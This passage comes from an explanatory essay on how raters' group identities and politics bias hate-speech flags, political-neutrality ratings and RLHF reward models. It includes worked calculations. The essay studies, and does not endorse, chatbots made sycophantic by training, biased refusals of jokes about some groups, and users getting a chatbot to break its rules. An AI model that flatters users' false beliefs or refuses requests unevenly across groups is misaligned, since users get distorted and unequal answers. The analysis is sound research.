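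A few groups stood out for judging attacks on their own group differently from other raters. Transgender raters did so often and in a consistent direction, and raters over about 65 and Mormon raters also differed considerably. An intensity above 0.5 with a prevalence above 0.4 would mean a difference of more than 20 points.

Some of these groups were tiny, though. The dataset has 60 Mormon raters, fewer than 1% of the total, and about 950 labels on posts that target Mormons. If raters saw posts at random, Mormon raters gave only about seven of those labels. By the same reasoning, the oldest raters gave fewer than 30 labels on posts that target old people. Since the method pairs each group member's label with every outsider's label on the same post, a few people can produce many pairs and make a result look more certain than it is.

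Some raters are generally stricter than others, which further complicates the results. Older raters, religious raters and transgender women labelled more posts as hateful almost regardless of the target, while teenagers, young adults, atheists and people with doctorates labelled fewer. A strict rater will be harsher than others about attacks on their own group even without favouring it. In an invented example, old raters flag 60% of attacks on old people and other raters flag 50%. For attacks on everyone else, the figures are 45% and 38%. General strictness then accounts for seven points of the ten-point gap, and the other three are specific to attacks on the raters' own group.

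Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, offers a systematic way to make this correction. It separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the student. For hate speech, a simple version would be:

log-odds of a flag = h − s + g

Here h is how hateful the post is, s is how much hatefulness the rater generally tolerates, and g is an extra amount that applies only when the post attacks the rater's own group. If the raters in the Google DeepMind project had been equally strict and judged equally bad conversations, g for hate speech would have been ln(1.44), or about 0.36.

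Sachdeva and colleagues used item response theory in 2022 to measure what they called annotator identity sensitivity. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, cite this work as evidence that a rater's race predicts systematic differences in labels. Also in 2022, Goyal and colleagues linked raters' identities to their labels in *Is your toxicity my toxicity?* It is well established that identity can influence labels, but researchers disagree about why.

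### Bias or knowledge

Suppose a chatbot writes a story about a banker who secretly looks after "his own kind". A Jewish rater may recognise an old antisemitic insinuation and flag it, while other raters miss it and see only a dishonest banker. If the same rater also flags a harmless complaint about parking outside a synagogue, a lower bar for flagging remarks about their own group is a better explanation than greater knowledge of antisemitism.

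A reward model trained on ingroup raters' labels would not distinguish bias from insight, but a developer should. Correcting for bias makes sense if these raters object too readily. If they notice harms that others overlook, the same correction would discard valuable labels. Giorgi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harsher ingroup labels may reflect insight, and they have no independent standard for judging which labels are right.

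Weidinger and colleagues favour the knowledge explanation, and their raters' written reasons give it some support. Ingroup raters more often objected when the chatbot referred to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype, such as a claim that a group is naturally good at maths. Outgroup raters more often accepted a disclaimer or a refusal as sufficient, but they seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass without comment. These patterns are only suggestive, because they come from reading a sample of the reasons and not from measuring an effect.

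Readers of hate speech often have to infer part of its meaning. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) distinguish between meaning that anyone can infer from cues in the text, such as a sign of sarcasm, and meaning that depends on the reader's existing beliefs. Raters with different backgrounds can therefore interpret the same text differently when they judge it.

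Prejudice can also affect how people judge abuse. Sang and Stanton discuss an experiment in which people with more anti-Black prejudice were less inclined to see hate speech against Black people as a hate crime and more inclined to defend it as free speech. Ingroup and outgroup raters could therefore differ because some outsiders excuse abuse they understand, rather than because ingroup raters are better informed or biased.

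Ostrowicki and Plisiecki looked for signs of knowledge in the wording each group reacted to. They took 44,813 labels on comments about people of colour from the dataset that Giorgi and colleagues used. They used a computer model to represent each comment's meaning as a list of numbers, then ran a regression to test whether those numbers predicted hate speech scores differently for white raters and raters of colour. White raters' scores depended more on open hostility, such as words for violence and disease, while the scores of raters of colour depended more on material that needs context, including emotional commentary about race and Spanish-language arguments within a community.

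This is what the knowledge explanation predicts, but the evidence is weak. The two groups mostly reacted to the same things, and their differences accounted for only 1.9% of the variation that the shared pattern left unexplained. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different model of word meanings, the groups still differed, but the themes changed. White raters also gave slightly higher scores on average, the opposite of what ingroup bias would predict. However, "people of colour" is a very broad ingroup, so an Asian rater who judges an attack on Black people counts as a member of the attacked group.

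Other findings are evidence against knowledge as the main explanation. If members of a group know the insults against it best, they might also be best at getting a chatbot to produce them. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between people who attacked their own group and people who attacked another, who made the chatbot break the assigned rule in 26% and 29% of cases respectively. This is only indirect evidence, because recognising an insinuation and manipulating a chatbot are different skills.

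Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, designed a study in which knowledge should have mattered a great deal. They wrote 30 posts about immigration, religion or gender that contained no slurs and could pass as ordinary opinion, but that people with direct experience of the subject would plausibly read differently. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of whom had relevant experience, such as immigrants labelling posts about immigration. Each person rated ten posts for harm from 1 to 5.

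People with relevant experience rated the posts as more relevant to their own identity or experience (3.38 out of 5, against 2.97 for the others), but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the others' (p = 0.61). With 52 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The selection was also coarse, since a member of any minority religion counted as having relevant experience for every post about religion.

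A second comparison in the same experiment gave a clearer result. Before labelling, 60 of the participants talked to a chatbot about their own experiences, and it wrote a short first-person account for them to consult as they worked. They rated the posts as more harmful than the other 44 participants did (3.12 against 2.78). In a sample of written reasons, 51% of this group's drew on their own experience, group membership or familiarity with that kind of talk, compared with 21% of the other participants'.

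Munir and colleagues conclude that belonging to a group may affect labels only when something reminds raters of the relevant experience. They acknowledge that the conversation may instead have hinted that the researchers expected people to find harm. But a hint should push everyone in the same direction, and participants who had the conversation agreed with one another less than those who did not. Some used their own experience to argue that a post was harmless.

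If a conversation about identity can raise harm ratings, a sentence in the instructions may too. This adds to the doubt about the nine-point difference in the Google DeepMind project, where matched raters read that they were well suited to judge from their group's perspective.

Researchers could separate knowledge from a lower bar with posts that they wrote themselves, so that they knew which ones contained a hidden insult. The two explanations make different predictions:

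| Material for raters to judge | If ingroup raters know more | If ingroup raters have a lower bar |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect insults that outsiders may miss | They flag more than outsiders | They flag more than outsiders |
| The same insults, with an explanation of what they mean | The difference shrinks | The difference remains |
| Open abuse that everyone understands | Little difference | They flag more than outsiders |
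| Harmless remarks that mention the group | No difference, or they flag fewer | They flag more than outsiders |

In Enock and colleagues' experiments, which cover the last two rows, participants flagged more of both the open abuse and the mild criticism when the target was their own side. Knowledge of hidden meanings can't explain that, so bias is the better explanation for the political groups in those experiments. The Google DeepMind project mainly concerns race and gender, where indirect insults have a long history and knowledge probably matters more. Without an independent record of which conversations broke the rule, the project can't show how much of the difference comes from bias and how much from knowledge.

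Six groups rated attacks on themselves less severely than outsiders did. This also fits the knowledge explanation better than the idea that people have a lower threshold for labelling attacks on their own group as harmful. Members may recognise a word as friendly teasing, or as a slur the group has adopted for itself. They may also have seen so much abuse that they have stopped reacting to it.

Weidinger and colleagues add that the people an insult affects arguably have a stronger claim to decide whether it is offensive, regardless of who is more accurate. No experiment could settle this, because it is a question of authority rather than fact. Many people who accept the argument for race would hesitate to apply it to politics, where it would let each party's supporters decide which jokes about their party go too far.

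### How little a rater's group predicts

Even if group membership affects labels on average, it is a poor predictor of how a particular person will label a particular text. Munir and colleagues discuss research finding that a model given a rater's earlier judgements predicts new ones far better than a model given only the rater's demographics.

In the hate speech figures from the Google DeepMind project, knowing a rater's group doesn't help predict individual verdicts, but the group does affect the total number of flags. If half the verdicts came from ingroup raters and half from outgroup raters, always guessing "no flag" would be right for 50% of the ingroup verdicts and 59% of the outgroup verdicts, or 54.5% overall. Knowing each rater's group wouldn't improve on this, because "no flag" is still the best guess for outgroup raters and either guess is right half the time for ingroup raters.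 Yet 10,000 verdicts would include 5,000 flags if all the raters were ingroup and 4,100 if all were outgroup. A developer who trains a model on the combined verdicts should care about those 900 extra flags.

Demographic descriptions are also a poor way to make an AI model imitate human raters. Giorgi and colleagues had a language model called Solar label the same posts while playing each human rater, using that person's age, race, religion and other traits. For each of 1,950 combinations of trait and target type, they compared how raters with and without the trait labeled attacks on that type of target. The human labels differed significantly in 900 combinations and the model's in only 65. In the 36 where both differed, the direction and strength of the model's bias had almost no relation to the human bias (correlation −0.1). Solar was a small model even in 2024, so current models may do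 better.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise a more basic doubt about whether many labels express a settled opinion. They looked for cases where one person had judged the same or nearly the same material more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated two requests with much the same meaning, both for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 for harmfulness and the other 0. In a dataset where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts, 16.7% of the ratings on equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

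This inconsistency affects the overall verdicts. Raters who were more consistent than the median rated harm 13 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than less consistent raters did. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. In Munzert and colleagues' survey, the effect of shared ideology was 10 points on a similar scale. The 13-point and 10-point differences come from different material, but they suggest that a developer's choice of which raters to trust can matter as much as the raters' politics.

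That doesn't mean the remaining 81.4% of verdicts were right or that the reversed ones improved. A rater who gives 100 to every dangerous request is perfectly consistent, so selecting consistent raters may partly mean selecting strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent raters improves the reward model.

Inconsistency is also unlikely to cause ingroup bias. In the same study, demographics, ideology and personality explained little or none of the inconsistency, so it probably affects every group about equally. Random answers would then shrink the measured difference between groups, and attentive raters may be more biased than the averages suggest. For example, if a quarter of raters in each group answer at random and the rest flag attacks on their own group 12 percentage points more often than outsiders do, the measured difference is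 9 points.

Preference labels may be steadier than these scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier than rating one on an abstract scale, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect more trouble with questions of values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral. Ingroup bias is also most likely to matter on those questions.

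Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but not errors that many raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could produce shared errors. For example, raters who spend weeks on distressing material might come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. Suppose raters normally choose the reassuring answer 50% of the time, but 70% of the time under strain. If 30% of the labels come from people under strain, the reassuring answer wins 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 50%, or 56% of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would still give 56%.

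So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not measure the effect. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than from comparing chatbot answers.

The strain of reading abuse could change how people label attacks on their own group. If a developer sends every attack on Muslims to Muslim raters, those raters will read more abuse of their own group than other raters do. Over time they might become quicker to flag it, or might stop noticing the milder cases. Preference datasets often record when each label was made, but rarely what the rater had read beforehand. A developer who keeps both records could test for this by giving the same raters randomly chosen items at the start and end of a shift and checking whether the gap between ingroup and outgroup raters' labels changes.

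## How people on opposing political sides rate AI answers

Many political answers from chatbots attack nobody, but a rater's politics can still affect the rating. An answer about whether to abolish the death penalty, for example, gives arguments that may support the rater's side or the other one. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of raters' politics in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They had 7,434 people in the United States rate 1,600 AI answers on 20 contested issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, and released the results as a dataset called PARETO.

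### Sides based on issues, not parties

Participants stated their position on an issue before they read an answer about it. For abortion, they chose between "legal in all/most cases" and "illegal in all/most cases". Their choice determined their side on that issue only, so a Republican who approves of labor unions counted as a union supporter. This classified participants more precisely than party would have. Each participant gave a position on four issues, and most took the liberal side on some and the conservative side on others.

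Stray and colleagues adapted nearly all of the 200 prompts from Reddit posts, with ten prompts per issue. Some were neutral, such as "Should Abortion be legal?", and others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) each wrote a default answer to every prompt, without instructions about what position to take. GPT-5.4 also wrote a separate answer arguing for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph per side. The answers were about 150 words long, and the researchers removed formatting such as bold type.

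Each participant read one answer on each of four issues and rated how far they agreed with seven statements about each answer, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree) in steps of 0.25. An average of 0.75 means that the typical reply was "agree", not that 75% of people approved.

Participants did not know which model had written an answer, which matters because a model's reputation can change how people respond to its answers. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive.

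### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues call an answer politically neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. To find it, they first discard any answer if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the one with the smallest approval gap between the two sides is the maximum equal approval answer.

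Here is an invented example for a proposal to raise the minimum wage:

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

Answer C has no gap, but both sides prefer B, so C is eliminated. B has the smallest gap of the remaining three, so it wins. Without the elimination step, an answer that everyone disliked equally, such as a refusal, could count as perfectly neutral.

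This standard gives both sides equal weight, even if one is much larger. It also measures approval, not truth. Stray and colleagues therefore chose questions that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and avoided factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they did not test this.

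### What each side approved of

To average across issues, the researchers classed one position on each issue as liberal and the other as conservative.

| Answer | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side | Issues on which it was on the frontier (of 20) | Issues on which it was the maximum equal approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
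| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

Raters gave one-sided answers about 0.75 when the answers favoured their side and just under 0.5 when they favoured the other side. The difference is slightly more than one step on the five-point scale and almost the same for liberals and conservatives. Some of it is ordinary disagreement rather than group bias, but a model trained on these ratings would learn all of it.

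Stray and colleagues found that the two sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally, with an average difference below 5%. Each side's approval of the balanced answer was about 0.06 (about 8%) lower than its approval of an answer that argued only for its own side.

The loss was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on cutting police funding. The researchers attribute these drops to people who object to including the other side's view at all. One participant complained that there are "not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

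Asking about fairness instead of approval almost eliminated the loss. Agreement that "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the participant's side. Participants considered an argument for their own side about as fair as an answer that presented both, so telling raters to judge fairness may not be enough to make them penalise answers that favour their side.

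Every model's default answers except Grok's scored higher with liberals, and GPT's had the largest gap. The lean varied by issue, and most default answers about school vouchers and hate speech scored higher with conservatives. Grok's scores from the two sides were almost equal on average because its answers leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. Both sides also preferred the balanced answers to Grok's, so Grok resembles answer C in the example above.

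On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. A score of 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) than to "agree" (0.75), although Stray and colleagues describe the result as a high rate of approval. So people on opposing sides can accept the same answer, though often without much enthusiasm.

### Charged prompts and common complaints

Based on both sides' ratings, answers to somewhat charged and very charged prompts received significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, and the drop was largest for default answers. A loaded question is harder to answer well because the model has to accept the premise, challenge it or avoid it. In about a quarter of their comments on default answers they strongly disliked, participants complained that the answer ignored or dismissed the user's point of view.

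Unlike real users, the participants had not written these prompts themselves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures that people who label answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do.

Participants strongly disliked 14% of the one-sided answers, 7% of the default answers and 4% of the balanced ones. An AI model sorted their comments by type of complaint. Of the comments on strongly disliked balanced answers, 45% called the answer one-sided or unbalanced, even though it gave each side a paragraph of the same length. This resembles the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Such complaints were rare, at about 2% of all ratings of balanced answers (45% of 4%).

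### Where Republicans and Democrats agree about slant

Approval doesn't measure whether people notice that an answer leans to one side. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans about this directly. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

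The questions named both options. For example, one asked whether the federal minimum wage should be "significantly increased or remain at its current level" (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*). Participants saw two models' answers side by side. They said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of any bias, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

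Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

Participants saw much more slant in some models than in others. OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, where a negative number means a slant towards Democrats. Participants thought it leaned left on 27 topics and had no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and participants thought it leaned left on six topics, leaned right on three, and had no slant on the other 21.

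Democrats and Republicans both saw a left-wing slant in the chatbots' answers. Democrats had no partisan reason to accuse a chatbot of favouring their side, so their agreement suggests that both parties were responding to something in the answers. The parties differed on how strong the slant was, which could still reflect ingroup bias or different ideas of where the political centre is.

Hall describes a later round of the research, from late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, though Democrats also saw it in three of five major models. Participants also rated the answers' quality. Each party rated answers that leaned its way higher than the other party did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

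This seems to conflict with the PARETO results, in which people gave the highest approval to answers that argued for their own side. But the two studies define a one-sided answer differently. Stray and colleagues instructed a model to write one-sided answers, while Hall and his colleagues relied on readers to say which answers were slanted. PARETO's participants rated arguments for their own side as about as fair as balanced answers, so Hall's participants may not have noticed the slant in some answers that favoured their side, and so counted them as unslanted.

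Whether newer models lean left by default depends partly on how researchers question them. In a 2026 Washington Post investigation, reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases. A replication in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias* got similar results with the Post's instructions, which limited answers to 30 words and so left little room for a second side. Without that limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and without any of the Post's standing instructions it fell to 34%.

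### Why these ratings are not preference labels

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that most of the methods it surveys take only preference labels as input. Neither PARETO nor the slant study collected such labels, but both measured something related.

Asking people to compare the slant of two answers is a suitable format, and people seem to be fairly good at such comparisons. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom which of two arguments from a BBC debate programme was further to the left or right. The resulting ranking closely matched the one produced by the best AI model they tested (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86).

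But raters can recognise a slant without disliking it. A Democrat may see that an answer leans left and still choose it because it is clearer, or because it leans left. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall similarly note that a "like" does not show whether slant affected the user's reaction. Slant judgements are more useful for finding mixed pairs, in which one answer leans further left than the other. A developer could then check which answer raters from each party prefer.

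Approval is closer to what a preference label measures, but PARETO's participants rated one answer at a time and never saw two answers on the same issue. Their average scores don't determine what they would have chosen. For example, the 0.06 advantage of own-side answers over balanced ones could arise in several ways:

- Everyone slightly prefers the own-side answer. The own-side answer would then win every comparison.
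- About 24% of people rate the own-side answer one step higher, and the rest have no preference. If the rest choose at random, the own-side answer wins 62% of comparisons.
- About 10% of people give the own-side answer 1 and the balanced answer 0, 16% rate the balanced answer one step higher, and the rest have no preference. The own-side answer then wins only 47% of comparisons, even though its average rating is higher.

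The way people are asked to judge answers can also change their verdicts. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings of single answers on a scale of 1 to 7 with choices between pairs of the same answers. The two kinds of judgement disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties account for some of this, since a rater might give two answers the same score but prefer one when choosing between them. The answers came from a small early chatbot, and the judgements disagreed mostly when two answers seemed close in quality. But the format sometimes affected which qualities mattered to raters. In one example, they gave the denser answer a higher score but preferred the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

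Preference labels also don't record how strongly people feel, which matters when one side outnumbers the other. In PARETO, liberals rated an answer arguing the liberal side 0.06 higher than the balanced answer, while conservatives rated it 0.21 lower. If a developer averaged the approval scores, the balanced answer would score higher unless more than about 78% of the raters were liberal.

With preference labels, a much smaller majority could be enough. Suppose 60% of raters are liberal and all of them slightly prefer the liberal answer, while all the conservatives strongly prefer the balanced one. The liberal answer gets 60% of the preference labels, even though its average approval is lower (0.64 compared with 0.69). Real raters would be less uniform, but a majority with a weak preference can still outvote a minority that strongly objects.

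Stray and colleagues filled their quotas of liberals and moderates within a few days, then had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract enough conservatives. A developer who hired whoever signed up first on the same site might accidentally end up with mostly liberal raters.

It is also unclear whether these judgements are as inconsistent as some of those that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. PARETO's participants gave similar replies to related questions about the same answer, which suggests that they weren't clicking at random, but they rated each answer only once. Researchers could investigate both problems using the answers that Stray and colleagues have published. They could show people from both sides a one-sided and a balanced answer to the same prompt, ask which is better, and ask again a few weeks later.

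## From biased labels to a biased reward

A reward model learns from the differences between answers to the same prompt. Anything that makes both answers seem better or worse by the same amount has no effect on it, so group bias can affect preference labels in fewer ways than it can affect flags.

### What cancels in a comparison

In a simple model, a rater's opinion of an answer has three parts:

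opinion = q − s − g

Here q is how good the answer seems to people in general, s is how strict the rater is about everything, and g is an extra dislike that applies only when the answer attacks the rater's own group. A rater who compares two answers acts on the difference between the two opinions:

difference = (q₁ − q₂) − (g₁ − g₂)

The rater's strictness has dropped out, and the extra dislike affects the choice only on a mixed pair, where one answer attacks the rater's group and the other doesn't.

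| Difference between raters | Effect on flags | Effect on preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Some are stricter about all content | They flag more of everything | None |
| Some rarely bother to report anything | They flag less of everything | None, because raters have to choose |
| Some dislike attacks on their own group more | They flag more of those attacks | Only on mixed pairs |
| Some are readier to report attacks on their own group, but don't dislike them more | They flag more of those attacks | Probably none |

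The bias cancels exactly only if it adds a fixed amount. If raters see attacks on their own group as 20% worse, the bias lowers their rating of a severe attack more than their rating of a mild one, so they will prefer the milder of two attacks on their group more strongly than outsiders do.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found two biases in Skywork, a public reward model, only one of which affects training. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a person as Black or white, or as a woman or a man, and selected pairs where this should make no difference to the answer. Skywork scored the same answer about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white person or a man. This bias doesn't affect training, because every answer the chatbot tries for a given prompt gets the same bonus.

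The bias that does not cancel is smaller. Answers that the chatbot had written for a white person gained 0.331 from the white version of the prompt, while answers it had written for a Black person gained 0.153. The average of these gains is the 0.24 that cancels. Half the difference, about 0.09, is a bonus for suiting the group in the prompt. The corresponding bonus for gender is 0.15. Answers to the same prompt differ in how well they suit the group, so this bonus affects training.

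Mixed pairs can bias the reward even when none of them compares an attack on one group with an attack on another. Suppose raters compare each attack only with a polite answer to the same prompt. They choose the polite answer over the attack on group A 95% of the time, and over the attack on group B 94% of the time. The reward model then scores the polite answer 2.94 above the attack on A and 2.75 above the attack on B, so the attack on B scores 0.19 higher than the attack on A.

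### Willingness to report, or how bad the attack seems

The flags in Enock and colleagues' experiments can't show whether participants saw abuse of their own side as worse or were more willing to report it. Only a bias in how severe the abuse seems should remain in preference labels, because a rater choosing between two answers doesn't decide whether to report anything.

Munzert and colleagues' hatefulness ratings support the severity explanation, and so does another survey experiment, in which Gubitz (2022, *Race, Gender, and the Politics of Incivility*) varied the target of political statements. White Americans were more likely to see a statement as uncivil when it targeted a member of their own party, and less likely when it targeted Black Americans. Participants in both studies judged statements rather than reporting them, so a greater willingness to report can't explain the results,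 although exaggeration might.

Willingness to act could also affect preference labels. Choosing an answer doesn't take the effort that reporting does, but the wish to help one's own side remains. A rater who finds two insults equally bad may still pick the one aimed at the other party, since this takes no extra effort.

No published experiment appears to have asked the same people to flag attacks, rate their severity, and choose between them. Anyone who uses a flagging asymmetry to predict preference labels is therefore assuming that the bias carries over from flags to preferences.

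### A worked example

Suppose the bias transfers in full. In Enock and colleagues' abortion experiment with one target per feed, participants' odds of flagging abuse were 1.63 times as high when it targeted their own side. The bias b therefore shifts the log-odds by ln(1.63), or about 0.49.

A chatbot writes two answers that are alike except that one insults group A and the other insults group B. A rater from A picks the answer that insults B with probability σ(0.49), or 62%. A rater from B picks it 38% of the time. If 73% of the raters belong to A, the same share as liberals had among reporters in the earlier illustration of unequal participation, the answer that insults B wins

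0.73 × 62% + 0.27 × 38% = 55.5%

of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(55.5/44.5), or 0.22. When the bias is small and equally strong in both groups, the gap is close to (2p − 1)b, where p is group A's share of the raters. It is zero when p is one half.

Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with higher scores, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use the formula for the ideal result:

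new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours answers with higher reward. β equals 1 divided by the weight on the penalty, so a weight of 0.2 means β = 5. If the chatbot started out equally likely to give either answer, the new odds are e^(5 × 0.22), or about 3 to 1, in favour of insulting B. This is a split of about 75 to 25. At β = 10, it becomes about 90 to 10.

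The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Group A makes up 73% of the raters in every row except the third.

| Assumption | A's raters who pick the answer insulting B | All raters who pick it | Reward gap | Split at β = 5 | Split at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 1.63 (one target per feed) | 62% | 55.5% | 0.22 | 75 to 25 | 90 to 10 |
| Odds ratio of 1.17 (both targets in one feed) | 54% | 51.8% | 0.07 | 59 to 41 | 67 to 33 |
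| Odds ratio of 1.63, with equal numbers of raters from A and B | 62% | 50% | 0 | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
| Every rater always spares their own group | 100% | 73% | 0.99 | 99 to 1 | over 99.9 to 0.1 |

The second row may be the most realistic, because a rater who compares the answers sees both targets at once. But a forced choice could also make the bias look much larger than it does in flags. Flagging rates vary because some comments are worse than others and some people flag more readily. When one rater compares two matched answers, those differences disappear, so even a slight bias could decide almost every choice, as in the last row.

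Random variation in the rater's impressions would reduce this effect. In the signal detection calculation for the same experiment, abuse seemed 0.30 standard deviations more severe when it targeted the participant's own side. If a rater's impressions of the two answers vary independently, the estimate falls from 62% to about 58%.

The values of β are also only illustrations. Demir and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001, which would mean a β of 1,000. But the formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, and developers usually stop earlier. Demir and colleagues stopped after 1,000 training steps and also rescaled the rewards for each prompt, so their chatbot may have remained far from that point.

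### Why borderline answers matter most

One objection to this example is that a chatbot shouldn't insult either group, and raters would strongly prefer an answer that didn't. Suppose the chatbot starts out giving a civil answer 90% of the time and each insult 5% of the time. The civil answer scores 3 points higher than the insult to B, which means raters prefer it about 95% of the time. At β = 5, insults to B would still be three times as common as insults to A, but fewer than one answer in 40 million would contain either.

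The objection holds for crude abuse but is weaker for criticism, jokes and refusals, where raters have no clear preference. A user who asks for a joke about a political party wants some mockery, so a civil answer that avoids the subject has little advantage.

This bias could lead a chatbot to refuse jokes about one group more often than jokes about another. Suppose some users ask for a joke about A and others for a joke about B, and before training the chatbot is equally likely to tell the joke or politely decline. Raters have no preference between the two responses, except that when the joke is about their own group, their log-odds of preferring it fall by 0.49. If 73% of raters are from A, they would prefer the joke to the refusal in 41% of comparisons when it is about A and 47% when it is about B. After training at β = 5, the chatbot would tell the joke about A 15% of the time and the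 joke about B 34% of the time.

Here raters always compared a joke with a refusal, and a six-point difference in their choices became a nineteen-point difference in the chatbot's behaviour. Users could easily notice the difference by trying both requests.

The bias might be stronger for mild content than for abuse. In the same abortion experiment, the odds ratio for mild criticism was 5.3. If that bias transferred in full to A's raters, 84% of them would pick the answer criticising B, and the reward gap would be 0.65. But few participants flagged any criticism, so this estimate is much less reliable than the one for abuse.

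### How a small gap in reward changes behaviour

Shapira and colleagues wanted to know when training makes a chatbot more sycophantic, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Their mathematics applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks, including which group it mocks. For a single prompt, the change in how often the feature appears is:

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / m

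Here p is how often the feature appeared before training, and m₁, m₀ and m are the averages of e^(βr) over the chatbot's original answers with the feature, those without it, and all of them. The expression is the covariance between having the feature and e^(βr), divided by m, so a feature becomes more common if the original answers that have it tend to have higher values of e^(βr).

In the worked example at β = 5, p is 0.5, m₁ is about 3.02, m₀ is 1 and m is about 2.01. The share of answers that insult B rises from 50% to 75%, a change of 0.25. If the chatbot had originally insulted B in only 1% of its answers, the same reward gap would raise that to about 3%. A chatbot that already gave the same kind of answer almost every time will therefore change little, even when its reward is biased.

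Light training makes the kind of answer with the higher average reward more common, but under heavy training a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. For example, suppose every joke about B scores 0.22, while 99 in 100 jokes about A score 0 and one brilliant joke scores 3. Jokes about B have the higher average, and at β = 1 they become more common. At β = 5, the chatbot tells the brilliant joke about A almost every time.

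### Tracing the gap back to the raters

Shapira and colleagues also work out what kind of bias in the labels produces a gap in average reward. They define a mixed-pair bias statistic. For each pair in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, it takes the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices and there is enough data, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when B is positive. For political jokes, P would be the share of raters who prefer the joke about B.

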